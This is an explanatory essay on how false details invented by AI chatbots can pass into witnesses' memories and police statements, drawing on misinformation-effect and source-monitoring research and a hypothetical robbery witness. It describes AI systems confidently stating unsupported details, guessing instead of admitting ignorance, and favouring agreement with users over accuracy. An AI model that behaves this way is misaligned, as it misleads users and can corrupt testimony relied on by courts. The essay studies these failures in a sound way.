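# How AI Confabulations Contaminate Human Memory and Later Testimony

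## AI confabulation, human memory and testimony

AI systems that write text, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, sometimes state false details as fact. People use these systems to summarise documents, tidy up notes and talk over their experiences, so some will read false details about events they witnessed. Psychologists studying memory have shown in many experiments since the 1970s that information a person picks up after an event can change what that person later reports about it. They call this the misinformation effect. A false detail from an AI system could therefore enter a witness's memory, then a statement to the police, and finally a file on which a court relies.

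In a hypothetical case, Carol is queuing in a petrol station shop when a man robs the cashier. That evening she types notes into her phone: grey hoodie, maybe 30, hand in pocket, shouting, took the till money, ran left, car door? The next morning she asks a chatbot to turn them into a paragraph. The result is fluent and mostly right, but the chatbot has added a gun, which the man holds in his pocket.

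### What counts as an AI confabulation

The gun is an *AI confabulation*, a false or unsupported detail that an AI system states as fact without anyone having intended it. Most people call this a hallucination, but definitions of that word vary. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) applies it to confident answers that are untrue. The paper *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) mentions a common alternative, which covers any output not grounded in the training data or the user's prompt. Grounding is the more useful test for testimony because Carol can check what she wrote, even though she cannot find out what the man had in his pocket. If he did have a gun, the sentence would be true, but Carol still did not see one, and a witness's job is to tell what she saw.

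Some confabulations contradict the material that the user supplied. If the chatbot had changed the grey hoodie to black, comparing its account with the notes would reveal the error. The gun contradicts nothing in the notes and adds a plausible detail to "hand in pocket", so a tired reader will probably accept it.

A lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false and makes in order to deceive. A model can add the gun with no such aim, simply because it is a plausible continuation of the text. A planted falsehood is a false detail that a person deliberately wrote or instructed an AI system to write. Researchers who study memory mostly use planted falsehoods because they need to know in advance which detail is wrong and who has read it. This is a reasonable way to learn how a false detail affects a reader, but it doesn't show how often AI systems produce such details unprompted, or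 whether their errors are as believable as the ones a researcher would choose. An omission is a true detail that the AI system leaves out. If Carol's paragraph left out the car door, her account would be less complete but would contain nothing false.

The word "confabulation" comes from clinical medicine, where patients with some brain injuries or memory disorders give false accounts of their own past and sincerely believe them. Like these patients, a chatbot that gives a false account has no intent to deceive. The rest of the comparison is weak, because the chatbot never experienced the events it describes and so cannot misremember them.

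Philosophers disagree about what to call the false statements that language models produce, though the choice of term makes little difference to the psychology of witnesses. Osler (2025) reviews the dispute in *Hallucinating with AI*. Critics of "hallucination" point out that the word means a false perception and that a language model perceives nothing. Several of them prefer "bullshit", in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of speech made without regard for the truth. Gunkel and Coghlan reply that "bullshit" is just as much a human metaphor, and that "hallucination" and "confabulation" fit better.

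### Why language models produce false details

Pretraining, the first stage of a language model's training, fits the model to the statistics of a very large body of text. Kalai and colleagues prove that this fitting would lead to errors even if every training sentence were true. They relate generating text to the simpler task of judging whether a given sentence is valid. Any model that generates text can also be used for this task, by counting a sentence as valid when the model gives it a probability above some threshold. They then show that, under conditions that usually hold after pretraining, the rate of errors in generation is at least roughly twice the rate of mistakes in judging.

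So models should produce more false details where true statements are hard to tell from false ones. Models rarely misspell words, because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays are arbitrary. If a person's birthday hardly ever appeared in its training text, a model can't tell the right date from the 364 wrong ones. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear there exactly once, a model that has only been pretrained should give false answers on at least 20% of birthdays. In May 2025 the team asked DeepSeek-V3, then a leading open model, for Kalai's birthday and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong. The contents of a particular robber's pocket are just as arbitrary, and no training text records them, but many stories include a robber, a pocket and a gun, so a model may add a gun that wasn't there.

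Later training could in principle teach a model to admit ignorance, but it often does not, and Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers score their models. Most tests give one point for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or an "I don't know". Under that rule, even a guess with a 1-in-365 chance of being right has a higher expected score than "I don't know". If a wrong answer lost a point instead, a guess with probability *p* of being right would have an expected score of *p* − (1 − *p*), or 2*p* − 1, so guessing would score better than "I don't know" only when the model was more likely right than wrong. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the version of the work published in *Nature*, again traces the problem to next-word prediction and accuracy-based scoring.

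*The System Hallucination Scale (SHS)* (2026) lists two explanations from other researchers alongside this one. The first is a mathematical proof by Xu and colleagues that no language model can be free of hallucination across all possible inputs. The proof does not establish how often errors occur on the inputs people actually type, which limits its relevance to everyday use. The second is that training on human ratings can favour agreement over accuracy, because raters prefer responses that agree with them. This could matter when a witness half suspects there was a gun and lets the chatbot know.

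The same paper also cites evidence that models have usable internal signals of their own uncertainty. If so, developers can train away some of the guessing, and current figures suggest that some developers have done so.

### How often current models guess

Artificial Analysis, an independent AI testing firm, publishes what it calls a hallucination rate, measured on the AA-Omniscience benchmark. In November 2026, the firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) listed rates of 59% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 55% for GPT-6.2 Sol, both at the setting that allows the most computation. Three weeks earlier, its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gave 50% for both Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, 11% for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon.

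A rate of 59% does not mean that 59% of the model's answers are false. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025), in *AA-Omniscience*, define it as

incorrect answers ÷ (incorrect answers + partly correct answers + questions not attempted).

Correct answers do not enter into it. The rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer when it has failed to give a right one, instead of giving a partial answer or admitting that it does not know. Suppose a model answers 600 of 1,000 questions correctly. That leaves 400, and at a rate of 59% it gives 236 false answers. It answers the remaining 164 in part or declines them. Here is the same sum for each model, with the 600 held fixed for the sake of comparison:

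| Model | Tested | Rate | False answers in 1,000, if 600 are right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | November 2026 | 59% | 236 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | November 2026 | 55% | 220 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | October 2026 | 50% | 200 |
| GPT-6 Astra | October 2026 | 50% | 200 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | October 2026 | 11% | 44 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October 2026 | 4% | 16 |

Real models differ in how much they know, which changes the totals. On the current edition of Artificial Analysis' test, *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, 79%, and a net score of 67. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, so about 12% of its answers were wrong. Its guessing rate, the share of questions it answered wrongly among the 21% it did not get right, was therefore roughly 57%. Gemini 4 Carbon got only 58% right but gave fewer false answers, about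 5%, so how much a model knows is evidently separate from its ability to hold back when it doesn't know.

These numbers do not apply directly to Carol's chatbot. Jackson and colleagues chose questions that only an expert in the field could answer, such as the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place, and gave the models no documents or search tools. Ordinary questions are easier, so false answers to them should be rarer. But they also told the models to answer only if confident and that abstaining is better than being wrong, an instruction few members of the public would add. The more basic difference is that Carol asked for a text to be rewritten rather than for a fact, so the relevant figure is how often a model adds something that the text does not support. Researchers who count errors in AI summaries measure something much closer to that.

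### Memory, belief and report

Psychologists describe memory as a process of reconstruction, in which a person builds an account of an event from stored fragments, general knowledge and whatever information is available at the time. *Cognitive and neural mechanisms underlying false memories* (Lentoor, 2023) divides memory into encoding, consolidation (or storage) and retrieval, and reviews evidence that errors can occur at each stage.

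During encoding, a person perceives the event. Attention is selective, so Carol may take in the shouting clearly but almost nothing about the man's hands. During storage, the new memory is linked to older knowledge, and later information can interfere with it for some time. During retrieval, the person rebuilds the memory and can attach a detail to the wrong moment, place or person, an error known as misattribution.

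In a classic laboratory task, participants study a list of related words, such as "bed", "dream" and "night", and some later remember seeing "sleep", which was not on the list. One explanation, fuzzy-trace theory, holds that people store the exact wording and the general meaning separately, and that false memories arise when they retain the meaning but forget the wording. On this view, a witness is more likely to falsely remember the gun than a wrong colour for the floor tiles, because a gun fits the general meaning of a robbery.

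Lentoor stresses that false memories are unintentional and are not lies. Even people with highly superior autobiographical memory, who can recall their own past in exceptional detail, appear as vulnerable as anyone else to having their memories distorted by misinformation.

The terms memory, belief and report have distinct meanings from here on. A *memory* is an experience of recalling an event as something one lived through. A *belief* is the acceptance that something happened, with or without a memory of it. A *report* is what a person says or writes about the event, whatever that person remembers or believes. The three usually occur together, though psychologists have documented cases where memory and belief occur separately. Carol could tell a detective about the gun in the same words whether she now pictures it, trusts her tidied notes, or is reading them aloud.

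### From an AI error to a record

For a confabulation to end up as evidence through a witness, six things have to happen:

1. The AI system errs.
2. A person meets the error.
3. The person accepts it.
4. The person later remembers it or believes it.
5. The person reports it.
6. The report enters a record.

An error reaches the end of the chain only if every link holds. Five links remain after the AI system errs. If each held half the time, given that the earlier ones had held, about one error in 32 would reach the end. The one-half figure is hypothetical, but the calculation shows why a striking result at one link cannot represent the overall risk. Most experiments cover only a few links, and they usually begin with a planted error, so they do not measure how often the AI system errs.

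AI errors can also enter a record without passing through anyone's memory. In *Mata v. Avianca*, a New York lawyer used ChatGPT for legal research and filed a brief with invented citations. The judge could look up the cases to check them, but no one can check what Carol saw that way.

Osler would object to describing the error as passing from machine to person. Drawing on the theory that thinking can extend across people and their tools, she argues that false beliefs and memories often emerge in the exchange itself. A chatbot serves as both a notebook and something like a conversation partner, and it can confirm and elaborate an idea that the user brought along. Her objection is strongest for long conversations, where Carol might mention the gun as a possibility and the chatbot might repeat it as a fact, making the first three links hard to separate. But a chatbot cannot correct a user from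 its own memory of the event, as a couple can correct each other when they recall a holiday they took together.

The single rewrite is simpler, and the chain fits it well. The chatbot adds the gun. Carol reads the paragraph on the bus, corrects the street name and leaves the rest alone. In a sense she has accepted the gun, though she never asked herself whether it was right. She might have caught it if she had compared the paragraph with her notes. Over the next ten days she rereads the paragraph twice and tells the story to her sister. By then she thinks of the robbery as involving a gun, and she has no particular reason to connect the gun with the chatbot. *The AI Memory Gap* (2025) reports that people misremember which of their own ideas and texts they produced with AI, and a short paragraph based on one's own notes seems easy to mistake for one's own writing.

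A detective then asks whether the man was armed. Carol says yes, he had a gun in his pocket, and she honestly believes it. The detective types up her statement and she signs it. Her original notes, which include "hand in pocket", are still on her phone, but the statement mentions neither the notes nor the chatbot. A prosecutor who opens the file in the spring therefore finds an eyewitness account of an armed robbery.

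## How a false detail met after an event changes what a witness reports

Nobody can compare Carol's statement with what she really saw in the shop. Psychologists avoid this problem by running experiments in which they supply the event themselves. Participants first watch a film or slides. Later they read a text or answer questions about it, and some of them encounter a false detail, called the *critical item*. A control group reads something neutral in its place, such as "traffic sign" instead of "yield sign". Finally, everyone takes a memory test on the original event. The misinformation effect is the difference in accuracy between the misled group and the control group. Most researchers also rotate the items, so that each one is false for some participants and neutral for others. Otherwise the misled group might do worse only because it got harder questions.

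### Broken glass and a yield sign

In *Reconstruction of Automobile Destruction*, Loftus and Palmer (1974) changed people's estimates of speed by changing one verb in a question. They showed 45 students seven short films of traffic accidents and asked how fast the cars were going when they "hit" each other. For other students the verb was "smashed", "collided", "bumped" or "contacted". The average estimate ranged from 31.8 mph with "contacted" to 40.8 mph with "smashed". The students were bad at judging speed anyway, and on average estimated 37.7 mph for a crash staged at 20 mph. Someone unsure whether to answer 30 or 40 might have chosen based on the verb, without any change in memory.

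Loftus and Palmer therefore ran another experiment and asked about an object that the verb only suggested. They showed 150 students a film of a crash, then asked 50 of them about speed using "smashed" and 50 using "hit", and did not ask the other 50 about speed. A week later they asked all the students whether they had seen any broken glass. The film showed none, but 16 of the "smashed" group said yes, compared with 7 of the "hit" group and 6 of the controls. Nobody had mentioned glass to the "smashed" group before then, so those who reported it presumably inferred it from the idea of a violent crash. Still, 34 of that group correctly said no, and six controls reported glass without being asked about speed, so the verb accounts for about ten of the 16 false reports.

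In *Semantic Integration of Verbal Information into a Visual Memory*, Loftus, Miller and Burns (1978) tested whether a misleading question could change which road sign people remembered seeing. They showed 195 students 30 colour slides, for about three seconds each, in which a red Datsun stops at a corner, turns right and knocks down a pedestrian. About half the students saw a stop sign at the corner, and the rest saw a yield sign (the American give-way sign). The students then answered 20 questions, one of which asked whether another car had passed the Datsun "while it was stopped at the stop sign", or at the yield sign. For 100 of the students, this question mentioned the wrong sign. After spending 20 minutes on an unrelated story, the students looked at pairs of slides and picked the one they had seen before. The correct slide was chosen by 75% of those whose question had mentioned the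 right sign but only 41% of those whose question had mentioned the wrong one, which is below the 50% expected from guessing.

This gap of 34 points overstates the harm, because the question had just reminded the comparison group of the right answer. The last experiment in the same paper has a fairer control and is closer to Carol's situation. Eighty people saw slides in which a man walks into a car park and a car backs into him. They then read a fluent three-paragraph description, supposedly written by someone who had looked at the slides for much longer. Some versions replaced the skis leaning against a tree with a shovel. Participants picked the right slide 70.8% of the time when the description left the object out and 55.3% of the time when it named the wrong one, a drop of about 15 points.

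### What happens to the original memory

In the 1970s Loftus favoured an explanation now known as *overwriting*, in which the yield sign replaces the stop sign in memory. Other psychologists proposed *blocking*, in which both signs are in memory but the newer one makes the older one hard to reach. It's also possible that many participants never stored the stop sign, or had already forgotten it, and so adopted the sign in the question. The difference would matter to a detective because the right cue might bring back a blocked memory, but no interview can recover one that was overwritten, forgotten or never stored.

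Loftus and colleagues tried to rule out gap-filling. They asked 90 people to add whatever they remembered to a diagram of the junction straight after the slides. The correct sign was drawn or named by 45% of them, and by more than half of those whose diagram drew attention to the corner by including the car, so many people had evidently stored it. The team also checked whether participants were knowingly going along with the questionnaire. In another experiment, they explained the purpose of the study after the test and asked people which sign they had seen and which one their questionnaire had mentioned. Of 17 misled participants who had chosen the wrong slide, only two (12%) got both right. The team conceded that they could not tell from their data whether the new information altered the old memory or merely competed with it.

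In 1985 the psychologists McCloskey and Zaragoza published a more basic objection. They argued that misled participants would do worse on the standard test, in which they choose between the true sign and the suggested sign, even if the suggestion did not affect anyone's memory of the original sign.

Suppose 40% of participants remember the sign. The other 60% guess, and half of them guess right, so the control group scores 40 + 30 = 70%. Now suppose a second group is asked a question that mentions the wrong sign. Again, 40% remember the original sign and choose correctly. Another 30% recall the sign from the question and wrongly choose it. The last 30% guess, and half of them guess right. Accuracy falls to 40 + 15 = 55%, though nobody has lost a memory. These figures are made up, but they almost exactly match the results of the skis-and-shovel experiment.

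McCloskey and Zaragoza's *modified test* leaves out the suggested answer. Their participants saw slides of a maintenance man repairing a chair with, for example, a hammer, and then read that he had used a screwdriver. The test offered a hammer and a wrench. People who had adopted the screwdriver but had never remembered the hammer would have to guess, so half of them would be right and the group would again score 70%. A lower score would mean that some people had lost access to their memory of the hammer. The last row of the table shows the expected scores if half of those who remembered the item lost that memory and, as before, half of everyone without a memory of it adopted the suggestion.

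| Group | Remember the item | Standard test | Modified test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Control | 40% | 70% | 70% |
| Misled, no memory lost | 40% | 55% | 70% |
| Misled, half the memories lost | 20% | 40% | 60% |

In six experiments with the modified test, McCloskey and Zaragoza found no significant difference between misled and control items, and concluded that there was no evidence of damage to memory. But the test understates any real memory loss by half, because half of the people who lose a memory still guess correctly. *Recognition performance level and the magnitude of the misinformation effect* (Payne, Toglia and Anastasi, 1994) lists the scores from all six experiments. Misled participants did worse in four of them, and the overall averages were 71.5% for misled items and 74.5% for control items.

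Payne and colleagues then pooled 44 results from modified tests by various researchers. Only 14 were statistically significant on their own, but overall accuracy was 71.7% for misled items and 75.8% for control items, a gap too consistent to attribute to chance. If everyone who did not remember was guessing, then about 52% of participants remembered a control item and about 43% remembered a misled one. On that assumption, roughly one in six of those who would otherwise have remembered the truth could not retrieve it because of the false detail. Unpublished failures could have inflated the average, but 30 of the 44 results were non-significant, so journals clearly did publish such results.

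The impairment was larger in studies where control participants remembered more, as expected, since a suggestion can't damage a memory that isn't there. This may also explain why McCloskey and Zaragoza found so little difference between misled and control participants.

Another part of the effect comes from deference, as some people remember both versions but report the false one because they trust the text more than themselves. *Mediators and Moderators of Reinforced Self-Affirmation* (Szpitalak and Polczyk, 2021) describes an experiment in which participants took the usual test, heard a full explanation of the procedure, and then answered again. Many of those who had given the false answer could now say correctly what the film had shown and what the text had claimed. By contrast, Loftus and colleagues found only two in 17 who could do so in 1978. In other research, some participants gave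 the false answer even when they had both the original material and the misleading text in front of them during the test.

In *The misinformation effect*, Wiechert, Verschueren and colleagues, including Loftus (2026), tried to separate deference from memory. They repeated the traffic-sign study online, using a car accident created in the video game *Grand Theft Auto* and statements from supposed fellow witnesses. Misled participants again reported the correct sign less often than controls. The team then offered four answers instead of two and had participants bet points according to their confidence, which gave them a reason to report what they remembered. The effect shrank but did not disappear, so deference explains only part of it.

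In a final experiment, Wiechert and colleagues presented the misleading material before the original event. If people choose a suggested detail because it is more active in memory than the real sign, they should choose it in this order too. The team found no misinformation effect on the two-choice test. This result fits overwriting or blocking better, since neither can happen to a memory that does not yet exist. But the team cautions that the order itself may have produced the result. For instance, participants may have relied on whatever came last.

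The drop in accuracy on a standard test comes partly from witnesses filling gaps in their memory with the false detail, partly from their deferring to its source, and partly from real memory loss, which seems to account for the smaller part. Nobody has yet determined whether the false detail overwrites the original memory or blocks access to it. That question matters much less in Carol's case than in the stop sign case, because she never saw what was in the man's pocket and has no true memory for the gun to replace. It would apply to her directly if the chatbot had described the grey hoodie as black.

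### What makes the effect larger or smaller

*What Fifty Years of Research on the Misinformation Effect Can Tell Us* pools 480 studies of 59,079 participants, published between 1975 and 2025. The average effect was 0.735 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, the average control participant is more accurate than about 77% of misled participants. But the effect varied so much from study to study that the average is a poor guide to any particular case. The misinformation effect may be several related phenomena.

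Some of that variation comes from timing. In their 1978 paper, Loftus and colleagues also tested 648 students at various intervals, up to a week after the slides. When the questionnaire named the wrong sign, 46% of the students who answered it straight after the slides chose the correct sign, compared with 31.5% of those who answered it just before the test. A false detail therefore does the most harm when it arrives after the memory has faded and shortly before the witness is asked about the event.

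Carol was fairly lucky by this measure, because she read the chatbot's paragraph the morning after the robbery and the detective came ten days later. In the 1978 experiment, the accuracy of students misled right after seeing the slides had returned to roughly chance after a week, when they had largely forgotten both signs. But Carol also reread her paragraph twice. *The history of an idea* (Loftus, Sutton and colleagues, 2025) reviews an experiment by Mitchell and Zaragoza in which people watched a film of a burglary and were then exposed to false details either once or three times. One false detail was that the thief, who was unarmed, had a gun. Repetition made people more likely to accept the false details.

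Timing probably matters because a person with a fresh memory is more likely to notice that a text is wrong. According to the *discrepancy detection principle*, a false detail is more likely to change what people report if they do not notice that it conflicts with what they remember. In 1979 Loftus reported that people resisted a blatantly false statement, and that seeing one also made them more resistant to subtler falsehoods. O'Donnell and Chan (2025), in *Does blatantly contradictory information reduce the misinformation effect?*, repeated that study under a plan that the journal had reviewed in advance. They found neither effect, as Loftus (2025) acknowledges in *Misinformation are people susceptible to blatant error?*. One ridiculous error in an AI summary therefore may not put a reader on guard against the rest of it.

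People are easier to mislead about peripheral details than about central ones, according to the survey of earlier work in *Self-delivered misinformation* (Stille, Norin and Sikström, 2017). A road sign is peripheral to an accident, while a gun is central to a robbery. Carol should therefore be harder to mislead about a gun, though one of the man's hands was hidden in his pocket. The burglary experiment shows that people can also be misled about central details, and so does a study of military personnel that Loftus and colleagues describe in the 2025 review. Misinformation after a harsh 30-minute interrogation in a training exercise led some of them to report a weapon or a telephone that had not been in the room.

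Whether people accept a false detail also depends on who supplies it. In experiments that Stille and colleagues summarise, participants were more likely to accept false details about a car accident from an innocent bystander than from the guilty driver or his lawyer, and more likely to accept them from a memory psychologist than from a four-year-old boy. None of these sources was a chatbot, so the results don't show how far people trust an AI system that helps a witness.

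Stille and colleagues made false details appear to come from the witnesses themselves, a source people have particular reason to trust. They showed 54 volunteers a four-minute film of a kidnapping and asked how far they agreed with 20 statements about it, such as whether the older man wore glasses. While a volunteer was busy with the second page, an experimenter used hidden stickers to change an answer on the first. The volunteers then had to explain their answers, including the altered ones. Most failed to notice the switch, and most of those who missed it later changed their account of the film to match. Only a small minority made the same change when nobody had tampered with their answers. The volunteers saw the false answers within minutes of the film, when their memory of it should still have been good enough to protect them.

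This is probably the closest match in the older research to a chatbot tidying up someone's notes. Carol wrote the original paragraph, and she read the chatbot's version as an improvement on her own words. The comparison is imperfect because the volunteers had to defend the altered answers aloud, while Carol only had to leave a sentence unchanged.

The witness's condition during the event also affects how susceptible they are to misinformation. Loftus and colleagues report in their 2025 review that people who were short of sleep while they watched a crime were more easily misled afterwards. Most studies find the same for people who were drunk during the event. People who are drunk only when they receive the misinformation may resist it better, presumably because they take less of it in.

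### Implanting a whole event

In all these experiments, people witnessed an event, and the researchers changed or added a detail. Other researchers have tried to create memories of entire events that never happened. In the best-known study, published in 1995, Loftus and Pickrell gave adults short accounts of childhood events, all supposedly supplied by a relative. One account was invented and described the participant getting lost in a shopping mall at about the age of six and being rescued by an elderly person. Over a few interviews, about a quarter of the participants came to remember all or part of the invented event.

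Later studies of this type reported rates anywhere from 0% to 65%. They used different events and degrees of pressure, and the researchers disagreed about what counted as a false memory. Some accepted the statement "I remember", while others required details that went beyond the suggestion. In *A Mega-analysis of Memory Reports from Eight Peer-reviewed False Memory Implantation Studies*, Scoboria, Wade and colleagues (2016) recoded the transcripts of 423 participants using the same seven criteria. These included whether the person accepted the event, added to it, described images or feelings, and never rejected it. They classified 30.4% of the reports as false memories and another 23% as accepting the event to some degree. The rate of false memories rose to 46.1% when the suggestion included personal details and participants had to imagine the event but were not shown a photograph of it.

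Distinguishing false memories from false beliefs can greatly change the rate a study reports. In 2015 Shaw and Porter reported that 70% of their participants had formed false memories of committing a crime in adolescence. According to the 2025 review by Loftus and colleagues, a reanalysis with different criteria put false memories at 26% and false beliefs at 43%.

Researchers disagree about what a false memory has to contain in a more recent study. Murphy, Dawson and colleagues, in *Lost in the mall again*, repeated the shopping-mall experiment with 123 participants and judged that 35% had a false memory. Andrews and Brewin, in *Lost in the Mall?*, reread the transcripts of that 35%, looking for six core details of the invented story, and found that participants explicitly recalled fewer than two on average. Being lost was missing entirely from the recollections of 58% of those judged to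 have a "partial" false memory and 20% of those judged to have a "full" one. Half of the group had been lost at some other time or place and may have been describing that, according to Royal Holloway, the London university that publicised the reanalysis. Andrews and Brewin would count only 4% of the 123 participants, or about five people, as having a false memory, compared with the 43 counted by Murphy and colleagues.

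Wade and colleagues replied in *Still Lost in the Mall* that memory is reconstructive, so we should expect a false memory to contain pieces of true ones. They are right about some cases. A man who was once lost at a fairground, but now remembers a shopping mall and a kind stranger who never existed, has a false memory in any useful sense. But their argument does not apply to people who never recalled being lost. Andrews and Brewin's objection seems right for those people, and 35% is too high. The pooled 30.4% comes from stricter coding, though it also depends on judges deciding from a transcript what someone is experiencing.

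Neither figure is an estimate of the chance that Carol will remember a gun. The people in these studies were told that a relative had vouched for the event, spent two or three interviews trying to recall it, and often had to picture it. They were also asked about early childhood, which most people expect to have partly forgotten. They had to accept an entire episode, whereas Carol only has to add one object to a robbery she saw. The rest of her statement is true, so if the detective checks it against the till and the cashier's account, the hoodie, the shouting and the missing money will all be confirmed, and he will have more reason to believe her about the gun.

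## How people lose track of where a detail came from

Carol had only read about a gun, in a paragraph on her phone. If she remembered that when the detective asked, she would leave the gun out of her statement, however clearly she could picture it. Psychologists call judging where a remembered detail came from *source monitoring*. Mistaking something read for something seen is a *source misattribution*.

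### How people infer a source

*Source Monitoring* (Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay, 1993) set out the framework that researchers still use. Its main idea is that people have to infer where a memory came from, because the memory has no label marking it as seen, read, dreamed or imagined. They infer the source from what the memory contains and from what they expect memories of each kind to be like. *Monitoring what is real* gives the example of a person who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures, and concludes that the story was on the radio rather than on television.

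Sensory detail in a memory, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice, suggests that the person perceived the thing. So does context, such as where it was and what happened just before. Traces of mental effort suggest that the person inferred or imagined it, because people who worked something out or deliberately pictured it often remember doing so. People also use plausibility to judge where a memory came from. According to *Source memory for advertisements*, a reader may decide that a statement must have come from a left-wing newspaper because it fits the paper's politics. Such guesses work well except when something appears in an unlikely place.

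These cues are reliable only on average. Johnson and Mitchell, in an encyclopedia entry also called *Source Monitoring*, note that some dreams are more vivid than some waking events, so anyone who treats vividness as proof will sometimes mistake a dream for a real event. People usually judge the source quickly, but reason it through when a mistake would have serious consequences. They make more errors if they were distracted during the event, if the possible sources are similar, or if they have to answer quickly. Right and wrong answers come from the same process, so a mistaken witness may not feel any different from an accurate one.

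The detail can even come from a person's own thoughts. Johnson and Mitchell describe an experiment in which people heard that a man had dropped a delicate glass pitcher, and often remembered hearing that he had broken it. In another experiment, people waited briefly in an office and later remembered books that had not been there.

Something similar may have happened to Carol on the bus. Anyone who reads that a robber had a gun in his pocket is likely to picture it, and Carol would have pictured it in the shop she had just left, under a grey hoodie she really saw. Ten days later, that image has a colour, a place and a time. She doesn't remember inventing it because it took no effort to form, and a gun is plausible in a robbery. Every cue she might use to judge where the image came from therefore suggests that she saw the gun in the shop.

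### Asking about the source

If people make these errors partly because they judge quickly, a question that makes them think about the source should help. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 in two experiments, which Nuest describes in *And That's the Way It Was?* (1993). Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half read an accurate text, and the other half read one that mentioned objects that were not in the picture. Half of each group then took a yes/no test on whether each object had been in the picture. The rest took a source test, in which they said whether each object had been in the picture, the text, both or neither.

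The misled participants who took the yes/no test showed the usual misinformation effect, but those who took the source test did not. However, some people in the yes/no group might have answered "yes" to an object they knew they had only read about, because the question was whether it was "present in the picture" and they trusted the text. People who took the source test might also have learned from its instructions that the text contained extra objects. So in the second experiment, Lindsay and Johnson asked the yes/no group whether they remembered *seeing* each object, and removed the hint from the source test. The results were the same.

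Lindsay and Johnson gave the memory test soon after people saw the picture and read the text. Nuest repeated the second experiment with a one-week delay. He expected the source test to stop preventing the effect, but it still did. He also found that people with vivid mental imagery remembered the picture better but were easier to mislead, as one would expect if they pictured what they read. *Source Memory and Eyewitness Suggestibility in Older Adults* reports the same contrast between the two tests among 128 older people.

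Many people who wrongly say "yes" on an ordinary yes/no test therefore still have enough information to trace the detail to its source, but don't use it. A detective who asks "Was he armed?" is giving Carol the yes/no test. He could instead ask whether she saw the gun, read about it, or both, but he would only think to do that if he knew there was something to read.

Source questions do not remove every error, however. In 1990 Lindsay published a stricter test, in which he truthfully told participants that a later account of the event contained no correct answers to the questions he was about to ask. Participants therefore had a good reason to leave out any detail they remembered from that account. Those who had received the account two days after the event, just before the test, were good at this. Those who had received it within minutes of the event, under similar conditions, and took the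 test two days later still reported some of the false details as things they had seen. They were very unlikely to be deferring to the account, because they knew it was wrong.

This complicates the 1978 finding by Loftus and colleagues that a false detail does the most harm when it is introduced shortly before the test. Lindsay's participants could trace a late detail more easily because they still remembered receiving it. When Carol read her paragraph, she could have checked the gun against a fresh memory, but by the interview ten days later she had also had time to forget where the detail came from.

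Belli, Lindsay and colleagues (1994), in *Memory impairment and source misattribution in postevent misinformation experiments*, found some of these errors after only 12 minutes. They showed 72 students the slides of the maintenance man that McCloskey and Zaragoza had used, followed by a text that was wrong about two of four details, such as the brand of a coffee jar. They told the students that the text conflicted with the slides on some points, and asked them to write down both versions of a detail if they remembered two, or to write the same version twice if they remembered it from both the slides and the text.

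The students named a false detail 117 times. In 11 of those responses (9.4%) they wrote it twice, in effect claiming that they had both seen and read it. The true rate of confusion could be higher, because a student who wrongly remembered a screwdriver only from the slides would have written it once, and Belli and colleagues could not have distinguished this from a correct memory of the text. It could also be lower, because the instructions encouraged guessing. The warned students also recalled fewer true details when the text had contradicted those details (36.8%, against 47.2% when it had not). Based on a separate group who never saw the details, guessing might explain about half of that gap. However, after further experiments with better control over guessing, the team concluded that some of the memory loss was real.

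*Intended and unintended effects of explicit warnings on eyewitness suggestibility* (Chambers and Zaragoza, 2001) found that an explicit warning further reduces errors even when people are taking a source test.

### What people remember about working with a chatbot

In all these experiments, the false details came from a text or recording that the participants had no part in making, whereas Carol's paragraph was partly her own work. In *The AI Memory Gap*, Zindulka and colleagues tested how well people remember which parts of such joint work were theirs. They recruited 184 adults in Britain and the United States, three-quarters of whom already used AI tools at least several times a week.

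In the first session, participants came up with five ideas for each of eight problems, such as how to reduce plastic waste in the oceans, and entered each idea as a few keywords. They worked alone on half of the problems and with a chatbot on the other half. With the chatbot, they had to paste in its words and could delete some but not type any. They then wrote one sentence about each of the 40 ideas, again using the chatbot for half. As a result, participants worded some of the chatbot's ideas themselves, and the chatbot worded some of theirs.

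About six days later, participants saw their 40 sentences mixed with 20 new ones. If they remembered working on a sentence, they said whether they had come up with the idea alone or with AI, and then whether they had worded it alone or with AI. They rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. Fewer than one in ten had guessed that the session would test their memory of their earlier work. The table gives the team's estimates for each way of working.

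| Idea | Sentence | Right about the idea's source | Right about the sentence's source | Confidence about the idea's source |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alone | Alone | 92.4% | 91.5% | 85.2 |
| With AI | With AI | 79.3% | 89.2% | 78.9 |
| Alone | With AI | 64.0% | 80.0% | 80.3 |
| With AI | Alone | 37.7% | 79.0% | 80.0 |

A week later, people who had taken an idea from a chatbot and put it into their own words correctly identified its source only 37.7% of the time, compared with 50% for random guessing, so they usually thought the idea was their own.

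A likely reason is that the researchers showed the sentences again but not the ideas. A person who recognised their own phrasing may have concluded that the idea was also their own. This shortcut gives the right answer only when the idea and the sentence have the same source, which matches the pattern in the table. The team also found that people's answers about an idea and its sentence were strongly linked, and 58% of participants said that writing style could help them decide. If people did use this shortcut, the 92.4% overstates how well they remember their own ideas, because many of them would have answered correctly without remembering having the idea.

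Participants' confidence hardly reflected any of this. When they had put the chatbot's ideas into their own words, their confidence averaged 80 out of 100, only five points lower than when they had worked entirely alone. When they had worked alone, they were about 11 points more confident in their right answers about ideas than in their wrong ones. For the chatbot's ideas in their own words, the difference was less than one point, so a listener could not have used their confidence to pick out the correct answers.

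They also claimed work they had never done. When a new sentence concerned one of their own eight problems, they said 39% of the time that they remembered working on it. The researchers had tried to make these sentences easy to reject by putting a distinctive name in each one, such as "AquaClean bio-magnetic kelp" in a proposal for cleaning the sea.

### Separating memory from guessing

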